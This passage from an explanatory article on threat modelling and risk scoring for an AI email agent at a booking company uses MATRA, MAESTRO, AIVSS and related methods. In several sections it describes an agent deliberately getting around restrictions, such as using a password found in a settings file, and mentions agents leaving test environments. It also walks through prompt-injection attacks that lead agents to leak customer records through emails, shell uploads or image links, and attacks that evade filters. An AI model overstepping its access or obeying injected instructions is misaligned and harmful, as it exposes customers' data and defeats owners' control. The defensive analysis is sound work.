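| Security and compliance | Permissions and legal duties, which affect every other layer | The agent's account can read every customer's data |
| Agent ecosystem | Customers, outside services and other agents | A customer trusts a fraudulent message because the agent sent it |

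Compared with STRIDE, analysing the system layer by layer makes it easier to notice parts that no one thinks of as being on the email's path. Monitoring has its own layer, so the analyst has to ask what would happen if the logs were incomplete. The agent framework also has its own layer, which should lead someone to ask who wrote the email plugin.

The layers are less helpful for understanding a single attack from start to finish. The theft of customer records begins in the agent ecosystem, passes through the framework and the model, reaches the database and leaves through a messaging channel. An analyst who fills in the table row by row would record parts of this attack in several rows and still need to connect them. The search for cross-layer threats is meant to do that, and it deserves at least as much time as the layers. MAESTRO seems better suited to a company with several agents, and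 several teams that are each responsible for part of the technology, than to a single developer.

### Working backwards with MATRA

MATRA, the method from Van hamme and colleagues, begins with harms. For each asset, the analyst asks the owner how badly the business would suffer if the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability failed. The answers become *impact scenarios*, each naming an asset, the property that fails and the concrete harm. The harm must be specific enough to investigate, such as "someone takes customers' personal details from the production database" rather than "data breach".

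The booking company has nine such scenarios. Three involve the theft of API keys, source code and secrets, or customer records. Another three involve poisoning the agent's memory, weakening its security settings, or corrupting booking records. The remaining three involve sending unauthorised messages, sending customers fraudulent messages to obtain their credentials, or running database queries heavy enough to stop bookings and payments.

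The analyst then draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a harmful outcome into the steps that would have to succeed for it to happen. In MATRA, a tree has four levels, from top to bottom: the outcome, the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques that could achieve them, and the attack vectors, which are the routes available in this system. The analyst takes most of the techniques from the catalogues and the vectors from the data flow diagram.

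For the theft of customer records by a malicious customer, the tree looks like this:

- **Outcome:** other customers' records leave the company
  - **Objective:** manipulate the model's behaviour
    - **Technique:** direct prompt injection
      - **Vector:** instructions in a message to the agent
    - **Technique:** indirect prompt injection
      - **Vector:** instructions hidden in an email attachment
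  - **Objective:** get the records out
    - **Technique:** send them with a tool
      - **Vector:** a shell command that uploads them to an outside server
      - **Vector:** an email from the agent
    - **Technique:** put them in a link
      - **Vector:** an image link in a Telegram message, which the app loads automatically
      - **Vector:** an ordinary link in a Telegram message, which the developer has to click

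The attacker must achieve both objectives, but needs only one working vector for each. The attack fails if the agent ignores the hidden instructions, or if it follows them but has no way to send the records outside the company. A defender therefore has to close every vector under at least one objective.

The image link is the easiest vector to overlook. The agent puts customer data into the address of an image and includes the image in a message to the developer. When Telegram tries to display the image, it sends the address to the attacker's server, even if the developer doesn't click on anything. An analyst who looked only at the agent's tools would probably miss this, because the leak happens in the app that displays the agent's reply.

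Van hamme and colleagues do not include reading the records as an objective. In their account, the manipulated agent queries the database and sends out the results in a single turn. A third objective, "obtain the records", would be a better way to model this, because the company might limit the agent to the bookings of the customer who wrote the email. With that limit, the attacker could still manipulate the model and have a way to send data out, but would have no other customers' records to send. The published tree has no obvious place to show the benefit of the limit.

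An analyst can reuse much of a tree for a different harm. The first objective, manipulating the model, stays the same. The second becomes unauthorised action if the harm is a loss of integrity, such as an attacker changing bookings. If the harm is a loss of availability, it becomes excessive use of resources, for example through a query that combines every booking with every other booking. The analyst should still remove branches that don't apply to the new harm, since an attacker who wants to corrupt a record doesn't need to get data out.

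The trees can also include likelihood scores, but they are useful without them. They show which steps an attack depends on, and anyone who disagrees can point to a particular branch.

### The accidental path

MATRA also uses trees for harm without an attacker. Here is the tree for the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings, with "condition" in place of "objective", since nobody is trying to achieve anything:

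- **Outcome:** the database contains wrong booking records
  - **Condition:** the model produces a wrong command
    - **Cause:** it misunderstands the request or the business rules behind the data
      - **Path:** a valid update command without the "unpaid" condition
  - **Condition:** the command changes the data
    - **Cause:** the agent runs its own commands without confirmation
      - **Path:** the database program runs the update from an account that can change bookings

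Both conditions are again necessary. A misspelled command would probably fail with an error, and one that only reads data could not corrupt anything. A command is dangerous when it is valid, changes data and does not do what the developer wanted.

The same accident could begin with an honest support email. A customer might ask the company to cancel "my old booking", and the agent might write a command that matches every customer's old bookings. The email contains no hidden instructions, so software that looks for prompt injection would find nothing. However, the second half of the tree is almost the same as it is for an attacker who wants to corrupt the database, so the analyst can look for measures that would prevent both the accident and the attack.

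Working backwards from harms is most useful here. An analyst who begins with "the bookings are wrong" has to ask about every way that could happen, including an honest request from the developer, which an analyst who begins with attacks has little reason to consider. But the method covers only the harms somebody thought to list. A sensible compromise is to draw trees for the worst harms first, then check the diagram against STRIDE and the OWASP lists for anything missing.

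### Choosing the threat sources

A threat source is the person, group or accidental cause that could bring about a harm. A bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service pose very different threats to the same email system, so the analyst needs to decide which sources to consider. Van hamme and colleagues adapt NIST's list to include individuals, groups, organisations, nation-states and accidents. They keep an attacker only if it has a believable motive and a realistic way to reach the system.

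Four sources remain for the booking company:

- **A malicious customer** has little technical skill but can write to the support address like anyone else.
- **A competitor** has moderate skill and might want the customer database or the source code. It could use email or a web page that the agent is likely to read.
- **An opportunistic outsider** leaves instructions on web pages and waits for an agent to find them.
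- **An accident** needs no motive or skill. It includes mistakes by the developer and by the model.

The malicious customer is the most realistic attacker, because the company invites customers to send text to the agent. The analyst can exclude nation-states because a small booking platform would rarely interest them. That assumption would be a bad one for a company that takes bookings for diplomats, so the analyst should write down the reason for each exclusion.

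Leaving out the supplier is harder to justify. NIST's list includes suppliers, and the company's email plugin comes from the OpenClaw community. The plugin's author may have no motive to attack a booking company, but someone who took over the author's account could reach every company that uses the plugin, even ones they had never heard of. Supply-chain risks also rank fourth on OWASP's list, so the supplier seems worth adding.

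Accidents should stay on the list for any agent that can act without confirmation. NIST's original guide also includes equipment failures and natural disasters, which the shorter version from Van hamme and colleagues leaves out. An analyst should put these back if the business depends on a single workstation.

The AI system itself is harder to classify. Van hamme and colleagues count a model's mistakes as accidents, which works for a forgotten condition in a database command but less well for an agent that deliberately gets around a restriction to finish its task. For example, a customer might demand a refund that the agent's normal account cannot issue, and the agent might find the payment password in a settings file and use it. Nobody attacked the company, but "accident" doesn't quite fit because the agent's steps all served a purpose. AI developers have reported cases of agents leaving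 their test environments, so deliberate circumvention by an agent deserves its own line in the list of threat sources.

The analyst can ask what the agent could do with its present access if it pursued the task by means the owner would forbid, without deciding whether the agent has intentions. The answer may include many of the same actions that a malicious customer could trigger, but the agent could take them without any hostile input, so removing every hostile email would not prevent this threat.

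### What LINDDUN adds for privacy

These methods can all miss privacy problems that involve no break-in. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed LINDDUN to find them. Its seven categories are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. "Unawareness and unintervenability" means people do not know what happens to their data or cannot do anything about it.

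For the support email, an analyst using LINDDUN would ask whether customers know that their messages go to Anthropic and remain in OpenClaw's transcripts. The analyst would also ask whether the agent could link a complaint about wheelchair access to a customer's payment history, and whether the customer could have both deleted. These privacy problems could arise even if the system works as the developer intended.

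LINDDUN can also conflict with STRIDE. Under STRIDE, a missing record is a threat because someone could deny what they did, but under LINDDUN a permanent record can be a threat because a person may have good reason to want deniability. The booking company needs logs to find out who cancelled a booking, but it does not necessarily need to keep the full text of every customer's email. Van hamme and colleagues leave privacy-specific analysis out of MATRA, but call it an important addition for systems that process personal data, which the booking company's agent does with almost every support email.

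## How is each risk rated?

The booking company's developer cannot fix every problem in the attack trees at once, so the analyst has to rate them. The usual method combines a harm's likelihood with its impact. Van hamme and colleagues adapt their version from NIST's 2012 guide and publish their lookup tables and worked scores, so readers can check how much a score depends on the rules used to calculate it.

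### Likelihood and impact

NIST splits likelihood into two parts. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates them with attacks meant to knock a company's website offline. The analyst estimates how likely an attack is, then how likely it is to cause downtime. If attackers tried four times a year and one attempt in four succeeded, the company could expect about one outage a year. The analyst judges impact separately.

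For attacks, Van hamme and colleagues replace the likelihood of an attempt with *capability fit*, which compares the attacker's skill with the skill the attack needs. They argue that the analyst has already excluded attackers with no motive or no way in, so those who remain differ mainly in skill. They combine capability fit with *residual success likelihood*, the chance that the attack vector works despite any existing controls. Skill is irrelevant to accidents, so for those the analyst starts from the probability that the mistake happens.

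This spares the analyst a difficult guess about how often people will attack. A High likelihood for a malicious customer therefore means that an attempt would probably work, not that anyone is likely to try this year. A company with three long-standing customers would get the same rating as one with 30,000 customers it doesn't know. An accident's rating does include how often the mistake happens, so the two ratings don't measure quite the same thing, even though they use the same scale. For this reason, the analyst should also note how many people could attempt the attack.

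The owner rates impact on three grades:

- **Low:** limited disruption or loss, with a quick and simple recovery
- **Moderate:** noticeable disruption or loss, with a recovery that takes effort and extra resources
- **High:** major disruption or loss, with a recovery that is slow or perhaps impossible

NIST's own scales have five grades each, according to a summary by Rolling Thunder Security. A three-grade scale leads to fewer arguments about neighbouring grades, but it also separates risks less well. Eight of the booking company's nine impact scenarios are rated High and only the poisoning of the agent's memory is rated Moderate, so the impact ratings barely help to rank them.

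### MATRA's three tables

The analyst looks up capability fit for each attack vector:

| Attacker's capability | Attack needs low skill | Attack needs moderate skill | Attack needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

A likelihood table then combines capability fit with the chance of success:

| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance of success | High chance of success |
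|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Once each vector in the attack tree has a likelihood, the analyst combines these into one likelihood for the whole scenario. The analyst first takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. The lowest of these values becomes the scenario's likelihood, because every objective must succeed.

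Finally, a risk table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |

The scores are calculated by numbering the grades from 1 to 3 and multiplying them. They rank the risks, but a score of 9 does not mean three times the expected damage of a score of 3.

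### Theft of customer records

The malicious customer has low capability, but hiding instructions in an email attachment takes little skill, so the capability fit is High. Nothing in the default configuration stops the instructions from reaching the model, so the chance of success is also High. The likelihood table gives High for the objective of manipulating the model, and would still give High if the attack needed moderate skill.

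Van hamme and colleagues give the shell command, the email and the image link a High chance of getting the records out. They give the ordinary link only Moderate because the developer has to click on it, but this doesn't affect the rating for the objective, since only the easiest route counts.

Both objectives are High, so the lower of the two is High. The impact is High as well, because disclosing customers' personal data has regulatory consequences. The score is 9, the highest possible.

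This result doesn't depend much on any one judgement. If the analyst had overrated the email route, the image link would keep the objective at High. If the model resisted many injections, and so had only a Moderate chance of being fooled, the score would still be 9, because the likelihood table turns a High fit and a Moderate chance into High. That rating is reasonable when the attacker can try again. If each email had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

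The scenario in which a competitor's web page causes the agent to run an enormous database query also scores 9, so the developer cannot use the tables to decide which of the two to deal with first.

### Corruption of booking records

For the accidental cancellation of paid bookings, Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance that the model writes a wrong command as Moderate. They rate the chance that the command then changes the data as High, because nothing restricts what the agent can write to the database. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate. With a High impact, the published score is 6.

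MATRA's impact assessment rates database corruption as High for an attack and Moderate for an accident. MATRA gives each scenario the highest impact for any threat source, so the accident is also rated High for impact. With its own Moderate impact rating, the accident would score 4, and its risk label would fall from High to Moderate.

Taking the highest rating is a cautious way to summarise a scenario with several possible causes, but it is misleading when the results describe the score as the risk from an accident, as they do here. The problem would be worse for API keys, where the impact is High for an attack and Low for an accident. An accidental leak with a Moderate likelihood would score 2 using the accident's impact rating and 6 using the attack's. It would be better to score each threat source separately and show the owner both results.

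The owner might still decide that 6 is right. If the company has a recent backup and can stop the refunds, recovery takes some effort, so Moderate fits. If the refunds have gone out and customers have booked elsewhere, High is easier to defend. In either case, the owner should rate this accident, not an attack on the same database.

The likelihood is also open to question. Under MATRA's written method, the analyst uses the likelihood table for accidents too, and a Moderate probability of a mistake combined with a High chance of success gives a rating of High. In the worked example, Van hamme and colleagues cap the rating at Moderate, arguing that missing controls cannot make the model's mistakes more common than they are. The cap makes sense, but a reader who followed the table would get a different score.

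| | Accident's own impact (Moderate) | Inherited impact (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood capped at Moderate | 4 | 6 (published) |
| Likelihood from the table (High) | 6 | 9 |

Analysts who agree on the facts can therefore score the same accident 4, 6 or 9 if they use different rules. An analyst who reports a score should also record the rules used.

### When the combining rule misleads

Taking the highest likelihood within an objective can understate the risk. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to get data out, each with a 30% chance of working. The rule gives 30%, but the chance that at least one works is 66%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact.

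Taking the lowest likelihood across objectives, by contrast, can overstate the chance that all of them succeed. If two independent objectives each have a 30% chance of success, the rule again gives 30%, but the chance that both succeed is 9%. The final rating may therefore be too high or too low, depending on the shape of the tree.

The errors are smaller when the steps are closely related. An agent that obeys an instruction to email customer records would probably also obey an instruction to upload them, so having both routes adds less risk than it would if the routes were independent.

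Scoring scenarios separately can hide the connections between them. At the booking company, memory poisoning has only a Moderate impact, but a poisoned note could later lead the agent to send out customer records, which has a High impact.

Van hamme and colleagues suggest considering the full attack surface (every feasible vector) as well as the easiest path. They describe this as a partial answer and leave a formal method to future work. In practice, an analyst can write the number of remaining routes next to the score. If a tree has one High route and five Moderate ones, blocking the High route lowers the rating, but the developer should know that the other five remain.

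### CVSS

Security teams already have a standard system for scoring software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains it, and many companies use it to set repair deadlines. Scores run from 0 to 10, where 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 or above is Critical.

An analyst produces a base score in version 4.0 by answering eleven questions about the flaw. Five concern how hard it is to exploit, for example whether the attacker can reach it over the network or needs an account first. Three concern damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system, and the other three concern the same kinds of damage to other systems. OWASP explains that the calculator groups combinations of answers that pose similar risk. Experts have given each group a score, and the calculator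 subtracts a little if the flaw is less severe than the worst case in its group.

The base score measures how severe a flaw is, but not how much it would harm a particular company. Analysts can adjust for that with CVSS's optional environmental questions. A more basic difficulty is that the booking company's most serious problem may not be a flaw in any one product. OpenClaw is designed to run commands, and the database is designed to accept the correct password. The danger comes from connecting them to an inbox that strangers can write to.

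CVSS also doesn't measure how easily someone's text could redirect an agent, or how much worse a harm becomes when an agent combines several tools. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) points out both gaps in a study of *skills*, which are add-ons that people write for agents such as OpenClaw. Two categories of dangerous skill had average CVSS scores of only 1.84 and 2.30, although these skills could leak data or bring in malicious components.

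Their alternative score rates five things from 0 to 3:

- how easily text can redirect the skill
- how sensitive its data is
- how hard its actions are to undo
- how far the harm could spread
- how much more dangerous other skills would make it

Redirection, spread and combination with other skills carry slightly more weight than the other factors. For example, one skill searches a mailbox and deletes whatever messages the user describes. It gets 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, which the formula converts to 7.2 out of 10, a High score.

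The low CVSS averages are suggestive, but a language model chose both the answers used to calculate them and the ratings for the alternative score. The share of malicious skills the system caught ranged from 35% to 95% depending on which model judged them, so another model might have found a different gap between the two scores.

### AIVSS and the problem with averaging

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to fill the gap by adding an agentic score to CVSS. In version 0.5, the analyst gives an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features: autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictability, self-modification, planning, awareness of context and opacity. The agentic score is the total, out of 10.

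Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used this version in August 2026 to rate threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents pay for things on a person's behalf. They write the formula as:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic score) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

*Threat maturity* reflects whether anyone has demonstrated the attack or used it in practice. Aviv and colleagues set it to 0.97, OWASP's value for an attack that researchers have demonstrated. The mitigation factor lowers the score if controls are in place. OWASP's own equation for version 0.5 doesn't include this factor. Aviv and colleagues set it to 1 to rate each threat before any controls.

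One threat in the study is mandate replay, in which somebody reuses a *mandate*, a signed record that authorises a purchase, for a payment that the customer did not approve. Its CVSS score is 8.9, and its agentic score in the simplest kind of deployment is 4.0. The average is 6.45, and multiplying by 0.97 gives 6.3. Including the agentic score lowers the rating from High to Medium because the system is only moderately agentic.

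OWASP averages the CVSS score and the agentic score to give equal weight to the flaw and to the agent around it. This can lower a flaw's score, even though an agent's features do not make a flaw in ordinary software less serious. With the 0.97 multiplier, the AIVSS score is lower than the CVSS score unless the agentic score is at least 6% higher than the CVSS score. If the agentic score were zero, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 would get an AIVSS score of 4.3. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the score falls from 9.4 to 8.7, even though the agent scores 8.5 out of 10 for agentic features.

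OWASP dropped the average in version 0.8. The CVSS score is now the starting point, and the agent's features close part of the gap between it and 10:

Increase = (10 − CVSS base score) × (total of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat maturity

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + increase) × mitigation

The agent's features can no longer reduce the score below the CVSS score. The mitigation factor still can, since it falls to 0.67 for strong controls, but strong controls are a more sensible reason for a lower score.

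The change makes a large difference to the payments study. The table shows two of the study's threats rescored with the newer formula, using the original totals for the ten features. The results are approximate because version 0.8 replaces one of those features, planning, with reliance on natural language. The figures for tool misuse are OWASP's own.

| Threat | CVSS | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
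|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate replay | 8.9 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Poisoning the agent's context before a purchase | 8.3 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| OWASP's example of tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

Mandate replay is in a lower band than context poisoning in version 0.5, but in version 0.8 both are Critical and almost equal. A team that used the older formula to decide which threats deserved a demonstration or an urgent fix could have left out mandate replay for no good reason.

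The newer formula has the opposite weakness of scoring too many risks highly. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are rated Critical and the other three High, which doesn't help a team decide where to start. In one example, the formula raises the score from 2.1 to 7.1 for an attack that gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. If an agent has 7.5 points for its features, even a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would be rated High, at 7.3.

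OWASP warns that the scores rank findings but don't measure how far apart they are, so teams should not average them across findings or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. It still considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because the two scores are in different bands. That seems too confident, because in version 0.5 changing one feature by half a point moves the score by about 0.24, so a small disagreement about one feature can move a threat into another band.

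### The payments study

Aviv and colleagues give an unusually complete example of rating, because they also demonstrated attacks, compared their threat list with another tool's, and asked other people to repeat the scoring.

In the Agent Payments Protocol, a shopping agent finds a product, fills in the mandates and passes them to the merchant and the payment companies. The customer may approve the final purchase, or set limits in advance and let the agent buy later. Google added the second option in version 0.2, in April 2026. The signatures protect a mandate from later changes, but they don't show that the agent had accurate information when it filled the mandate in.

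The researchers divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys and identities to keeping records for disputes. They also described five architectures:

| Architecture | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| Single agents | One shopping agent deals with one merchant agent |
| Separate tools | Each side also has its own tool server |
| Several agents | Specialised agents share the work on each side |
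| Marketplace | One marketplace stands in front of many merchants |
| Shared tools | Both sides use the same tool server |

An analysis using MAESTRO's layers found 48 threats. Ten change what a mandate means, nine make the wrong party appear to have authorised something, and thirteen corrupt trusted software or services. Nine break the link between an approval and the transaction that uses it, and seven leave nobody clearly accountable.

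The researchers scored each threat separately for every architecture in which it could occur. Mandate replay rises from 6.3 with a single agent to 6.7 with several, because multiple agents can reuse the same approval at the same time. A score copied from another company's deployment may therefore be wrong even if both companies use the same protocol.

Eight threats reached the High band in at least one architecture. No complete public deployment existed to test, so the researchers built their own and used five demonstrations to cover all eight:

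| High threats | What happened in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| A changed prompt in a checking agent, poisoned context and manipulated tool data | A customer wanted a camera for at most $50, but the agent obtained approval to spend up to $80 |
| Confusion between tools and confusion about a caller's role | A competitor's tool received requests meant for the official one, then used the transaction details to reach tools reserved for the payment service |
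| Poor separation between merchants | A merchant obtained payment tokens belonging to a rival's customers |
| A downgrade to an older version | The agent accepted a look-alike address and lost the newer version's protection against replay |
| False risk information | A fraudster's own agent reported a low risk and an identity check that never happened |

In the camera demonstration, the approval screen showed the $80 limit but described it as headroom for the checkout. The customer agreed, partly because the checking agent had raised no warning. The attack needs all three weaknesses, but AIVSS scores each one separately and has no rule for scoring the combination. A MATRA attack tree handles this better because it shows which steps must succeed together.

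The demonstrations are good evidence that the attacks can work where a deployment has the weaknesses they need, but they can't show how common those weaknesses will be in real deployments. Because the researchers report demonstrations only for threats rated High, the results also can't show that the other 40 threats are less dangerous. Demonstrating a few Medium threats, starting with mandate replay, would have been a useful check on the ratings.

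The researchers also built a scanner that looks for the threats by checking source code and settings, comparing the rules that different parts of the system follow, and running attacks against a test copy. Using all three methods, it found 14 of 18 threats in the test deployments. Three of the four it missed were forms of context poisoning, including the High-rated form in the architecture with several agents. A clean scan is therefore not enough reason to lower the rating for context poisoning.

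### Comparing the list with STRIDE-GPT

A threat has to be listed before it can be rated, so Aviv and colleagues checked their 48 threats against the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to produce a STRIDE analysis. They ran it once for each architecture and obtained 124 threat descriptions. They then used another language model to search those descriptions for each of the 48 threats.

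STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats (67%), 19 fully and 13 partly. It did best on threats that make the wrong party appear to have authorised something, finding eight of nine at least in part. It did worst on threats to accountability, finding three of seven. All 124 of its descriptions matched something already on the researchers' list.

The comparison suggests that STRIDE-GPT alone would have left gaps, but the figure of 67% is uncertain. One run per architecture cannot show how much the results vary. The researchers also gave the tool their own description of a purchase and its security requirements, which may have made the lists more alike. They checked the matches by hand but did not recheck the 16 cases in which the judging model found no match. Two outside specialists eventually agreed that all 16 were valid, separate threats, but they were not asked to search STRIDE-GPT's output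 for matches the model had missed.

### Do different people give the same rating?

One person assigned the study's original scores. To see whether others would agree, the researchers recruited eight people from universities and industry to rate a sample of 25 threats between them. Everyone rated the same five threats, and each person also rated one of two batches of ten, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters answered the CVSS questions and scored the ten agentic features, and the researchers calculated the bands from those answers and scores.

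The raters reproduced the original band in 111 of the 120 cases (92.5%). Pairs of raters agreed with each other on the band 92% of the time.

Some of that agreement could be luck, especially if most threats belong in the same band. The researchers therefore calculated two statistics that allow for chance, on which 1 means perfect agreement. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.00), and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 (0.52 to 0.98). The researchers had hoped the lower end of the AC2 interval would be at least 0.61, and it was. The alpha interval extends below 0.61, so the claim of strong agreement depends partly on the choice of statistic.

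The wide bands also help raters agree. In version 0.5, the CVSS score and the agentic score can total anywhere from about 8.2 to 14.3 out of 20 and still produce a Medium rating, so two raters could disagree about several features without changing the band. That is a good reason to report bands instead of decimals, but raters who agree on the band may still have assessed the threat differently.

The raters had also completed two practice examples, and the researchers had already chosen the threats and the architecture for each one. The result is therefore good evidence that trained people can apply this scoring guide consistently. But it is no evidence that the guide measures risk correctly, because all eight raters could follow the averaging formula and still underrate mandate replay.

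### Coarse grades or numerical estimates?

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) replaces grades with estimates of how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. The analyst usually gives each estimate as a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from these ranges thousands of times to estimate how likely losses of different sizes are.

Here is a simple version with invented figures. Suppose the booking company expects two attempts a year to steal customer records, each with a 20% chance of success, and that a theft would cost $50,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. Suppose also that the developer asks the agent for 50 bulk changes a year, that one in 100 goes badly wrong, and that each accident costs $4,000. The expected loss from these accidents is $2,000 a year.

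MATRA's published scores put the two risks in the same order, with 9 for the theft and 6 for the accident. The estimates also show that the theft is ten times as costly, which helps with spending decisions. A control that costs $5,000 a year and halves the number of thefts would save $10,000. The same spending on the accidents could never pay for itself, because they cost less than $5,000 a year.

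The weakness is obvious when the analyst replaces the invented figures with ranges that reflect the analyst's uncertainty. There might be anywhere from one attempted theft every five years to ten a year, and the chance of success might be anywhere from 5% to 60%. The company could then expect anything from one successful theft a century to six a year. A simulation would turn these ranges into a curve but add no information about attackers.

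Databases of past incidents only partly solve this. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,200 reported AI incidents to sort failures into 29 groups. Its method multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for factors such as regulation and where the system is used, and runs a Monte Carlo simulation to show how much the score might vary. Incident reports help identify what goes wrong, but they don't count the systems that ran without trouble, so they cannot show how often a system like the booking company's will fail. The method also still produces a score, which cannot be compared with the price of a control as an expected loss can.

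Coarse grades are easy to defend when the company has little data and the decision is simple. The booking company doesn't need to know whether to expect theft twice a year or once a decade before it limits whom the agent can email, because the change is cheap and the possible harm is serious. Grades would be more useful if the analyst defined them in advance, for example with High meaning at least once a year and Low meaning less than once in ten years. Otherwise two people can agree on "Moderate" while assuming very different frequencies.

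Numerical estimates are worth the extra work when the decision depends on an amount, such as how much insurance to buy or whether an expensive control is worthwhile. They also need at least some real data. The company can probably estimate the cost of a day without bookings from its accounts, and it can measure how often the agent causes accidents by giving it realistic requests on a copy of the database. If 300 representative trials produced no damaging command, the true rate would probably be below 1%. At 50 bulk changes a year, that is less than one accident every two years. The company would learn much less about attacks from the same test, because attackers choose their own requests.

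Van hamme and colleagues allow either approach within MATRA, so an analyst can mix them. The booking company could use grades for the malicious customer, whose behaviour it can hardly predict, and numbers for the agent's own mistakes.

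## Which controls reduce the risk, and how are they checked?

Once the analyst has rated the risks, the booking company's developer can respond to each one in four ways. The developer can reduce a risk, for example by giving the agent a database account that cannot change bookings. They can avoid it by removing the email plugin and answering customers personally. They can transfer part of it by insuring against the cost of a data breach, although an insurer cannot win back lost customers. Or they can accept it. For example, the agent will sometimes misstate the office's opening hours, but correcting this afterwards may be cheaper than checking every reply.

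Most controls leave some risk, called residual risk, and the developer also has to choose how to respond to it. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the residual risk from prompt injection may not be a good use for a language model.

### Theft of customer records

The theft of customer records by a malicious customer starts with a score of 9. Van hamme and colleagues first put the agent's shell in a container with no network connection. This stops a shell command from uploading the records, but the score stays at 9 because the agent's emails and the image link in Telegram don't pass through the container.

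They then add two more controls. An allow-list restricts whom the agent can email, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites links that contain encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. The published score falls to 3. The model is as easy to fool as before, so the whole improvement comes from blocking the routes by which data can leave. All three controls are needed for this reduction, because any two leave one easy route open and the score at 9.

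The drop to 3 depends on an assumption about skill. The controls give each route a Low chance of success, but under MATRA's likelihood table, the likelihood is Low only if the attacker's capability fit is Moderate or Low. If the fit is High, the likelihood is Moderate and the score is 6. The malicious customer has little skill, so the score is 3 only if every route takes at least moderate skill. Yet Van hamme and colleagues describe the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions, which suggests a High fit. Even if the routes did take moderate skill, a competitor with moderate skill would score 6, so 6 seems to be the safer figure.

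A more important problem than the arithmetic is that the allow-list has to include customers, because the agent's job is to answer them. In this scenario the attacker is a customer, so the agent could send them the stolen records in a reply. Because the browser runs outside the container, the agent could also leak customer data by opening a web address that contains it. The score should stay at 9 unless the developer closes both routes.

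Limiting which records the agent can obtain would be better. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The developer could set up a separate email agent with no shell, whose only database tool returns the bookings of whoever sent the email. Ordinary software would fill in the sender's identity, so the model could not retrieve anyone else's records.

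If the attack tree included "obtain the records" as a third objective, this control would reduce the score to 3 or 6, depending on the fit, even if every way out for the data stayed open. Someone who forged a customer's address could still see that customer's bookings, so the company would need to verify senders too. But leaking one customer's bookings is much less serious than leaking the whole database.

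### Corrupted bookings and heavy queries

Van hamme and colleagues address the accidental cancellation of paid bookings by giving the agent a read-only database account, which lowers the score from 6 to 3. The model may still write the wrong command, but the database will not run it.

The published drop from 6 to 3 relies on a separate rule for accidents, under which a Low chance of success makes the likelihood Low. The likelihood table would instead give a score of 9 before the control, as the previous section explained, and 6 after it, because the table turns a High probability of an event and a Low chance of success into Moderate. The accident rule is more sensible here because a database permission blocks the update completely.

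The permission helps only if the agent has no other way to log in, so the developer also has to move the production password out of the settings file in the agent's workspace.

A read-only account doesn't prevent outages either, since a query that changes nothing can still overload the database. Van hamme and colleagues suggest limiting how long a query can run, rejecting queries that are estimated to use a lot of resources, and limiting the number of connections. They then lower the competitor's score from 9 to 3. Under their tables, a score of 3 requires an attack that takes high skill, because a competitor with moderate skill is a High fit for anything easier. Their example query is one line long, so a score of 6 is easier to defend.

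PostgreSQL lets users change the time limit for their own session, so an agent with a shell could switch it off. A small program between the agent and the database could enforce the limit more reliably.

The table compares the published scores with those from the likelihood table, assuming a High fit for the attackers.

| Risk | Controls | Published score | Score from the likelihood table |
|---|---|---|---|
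| Theft of records by a customer | None | 9 | 9 |
| | Container without a network connection | 9 | 9 |
| | Container, email allow-list and output sanitisation | 3 | 6 |
| Outage caused by a competitor | None | 9 | 9 |
| | Query limits | 3 | 6 |
| Accidental corruption of bookings | None | 6 | 9 |
| | Read-only account | 3 | 6 |

The full set of controls reduces the risk in both columns, but the remaining risk is Moderate in one and High in the other. That difference could change the developer's decision to accept the risk.

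### Limits on actions or filters on text?

The developer could instead try to filter out hostile instructions before they reach the agent. The filter, often a second AI model, blocks any incoming text that looks like an injected instruction. This option is attractive because the agent keeps all its abilities.

Attackers can reword their messages to evade detectors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that adapted to each defence and got past every detector tested, even when several were used together. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on cases where attacks often worked. Without a defence, 58% of attacks succeeded. Ready-made filters reduced this to about 44%, and firmer instructions to the agent reduced it to 14% but made some models worse at their ordinary tasks.

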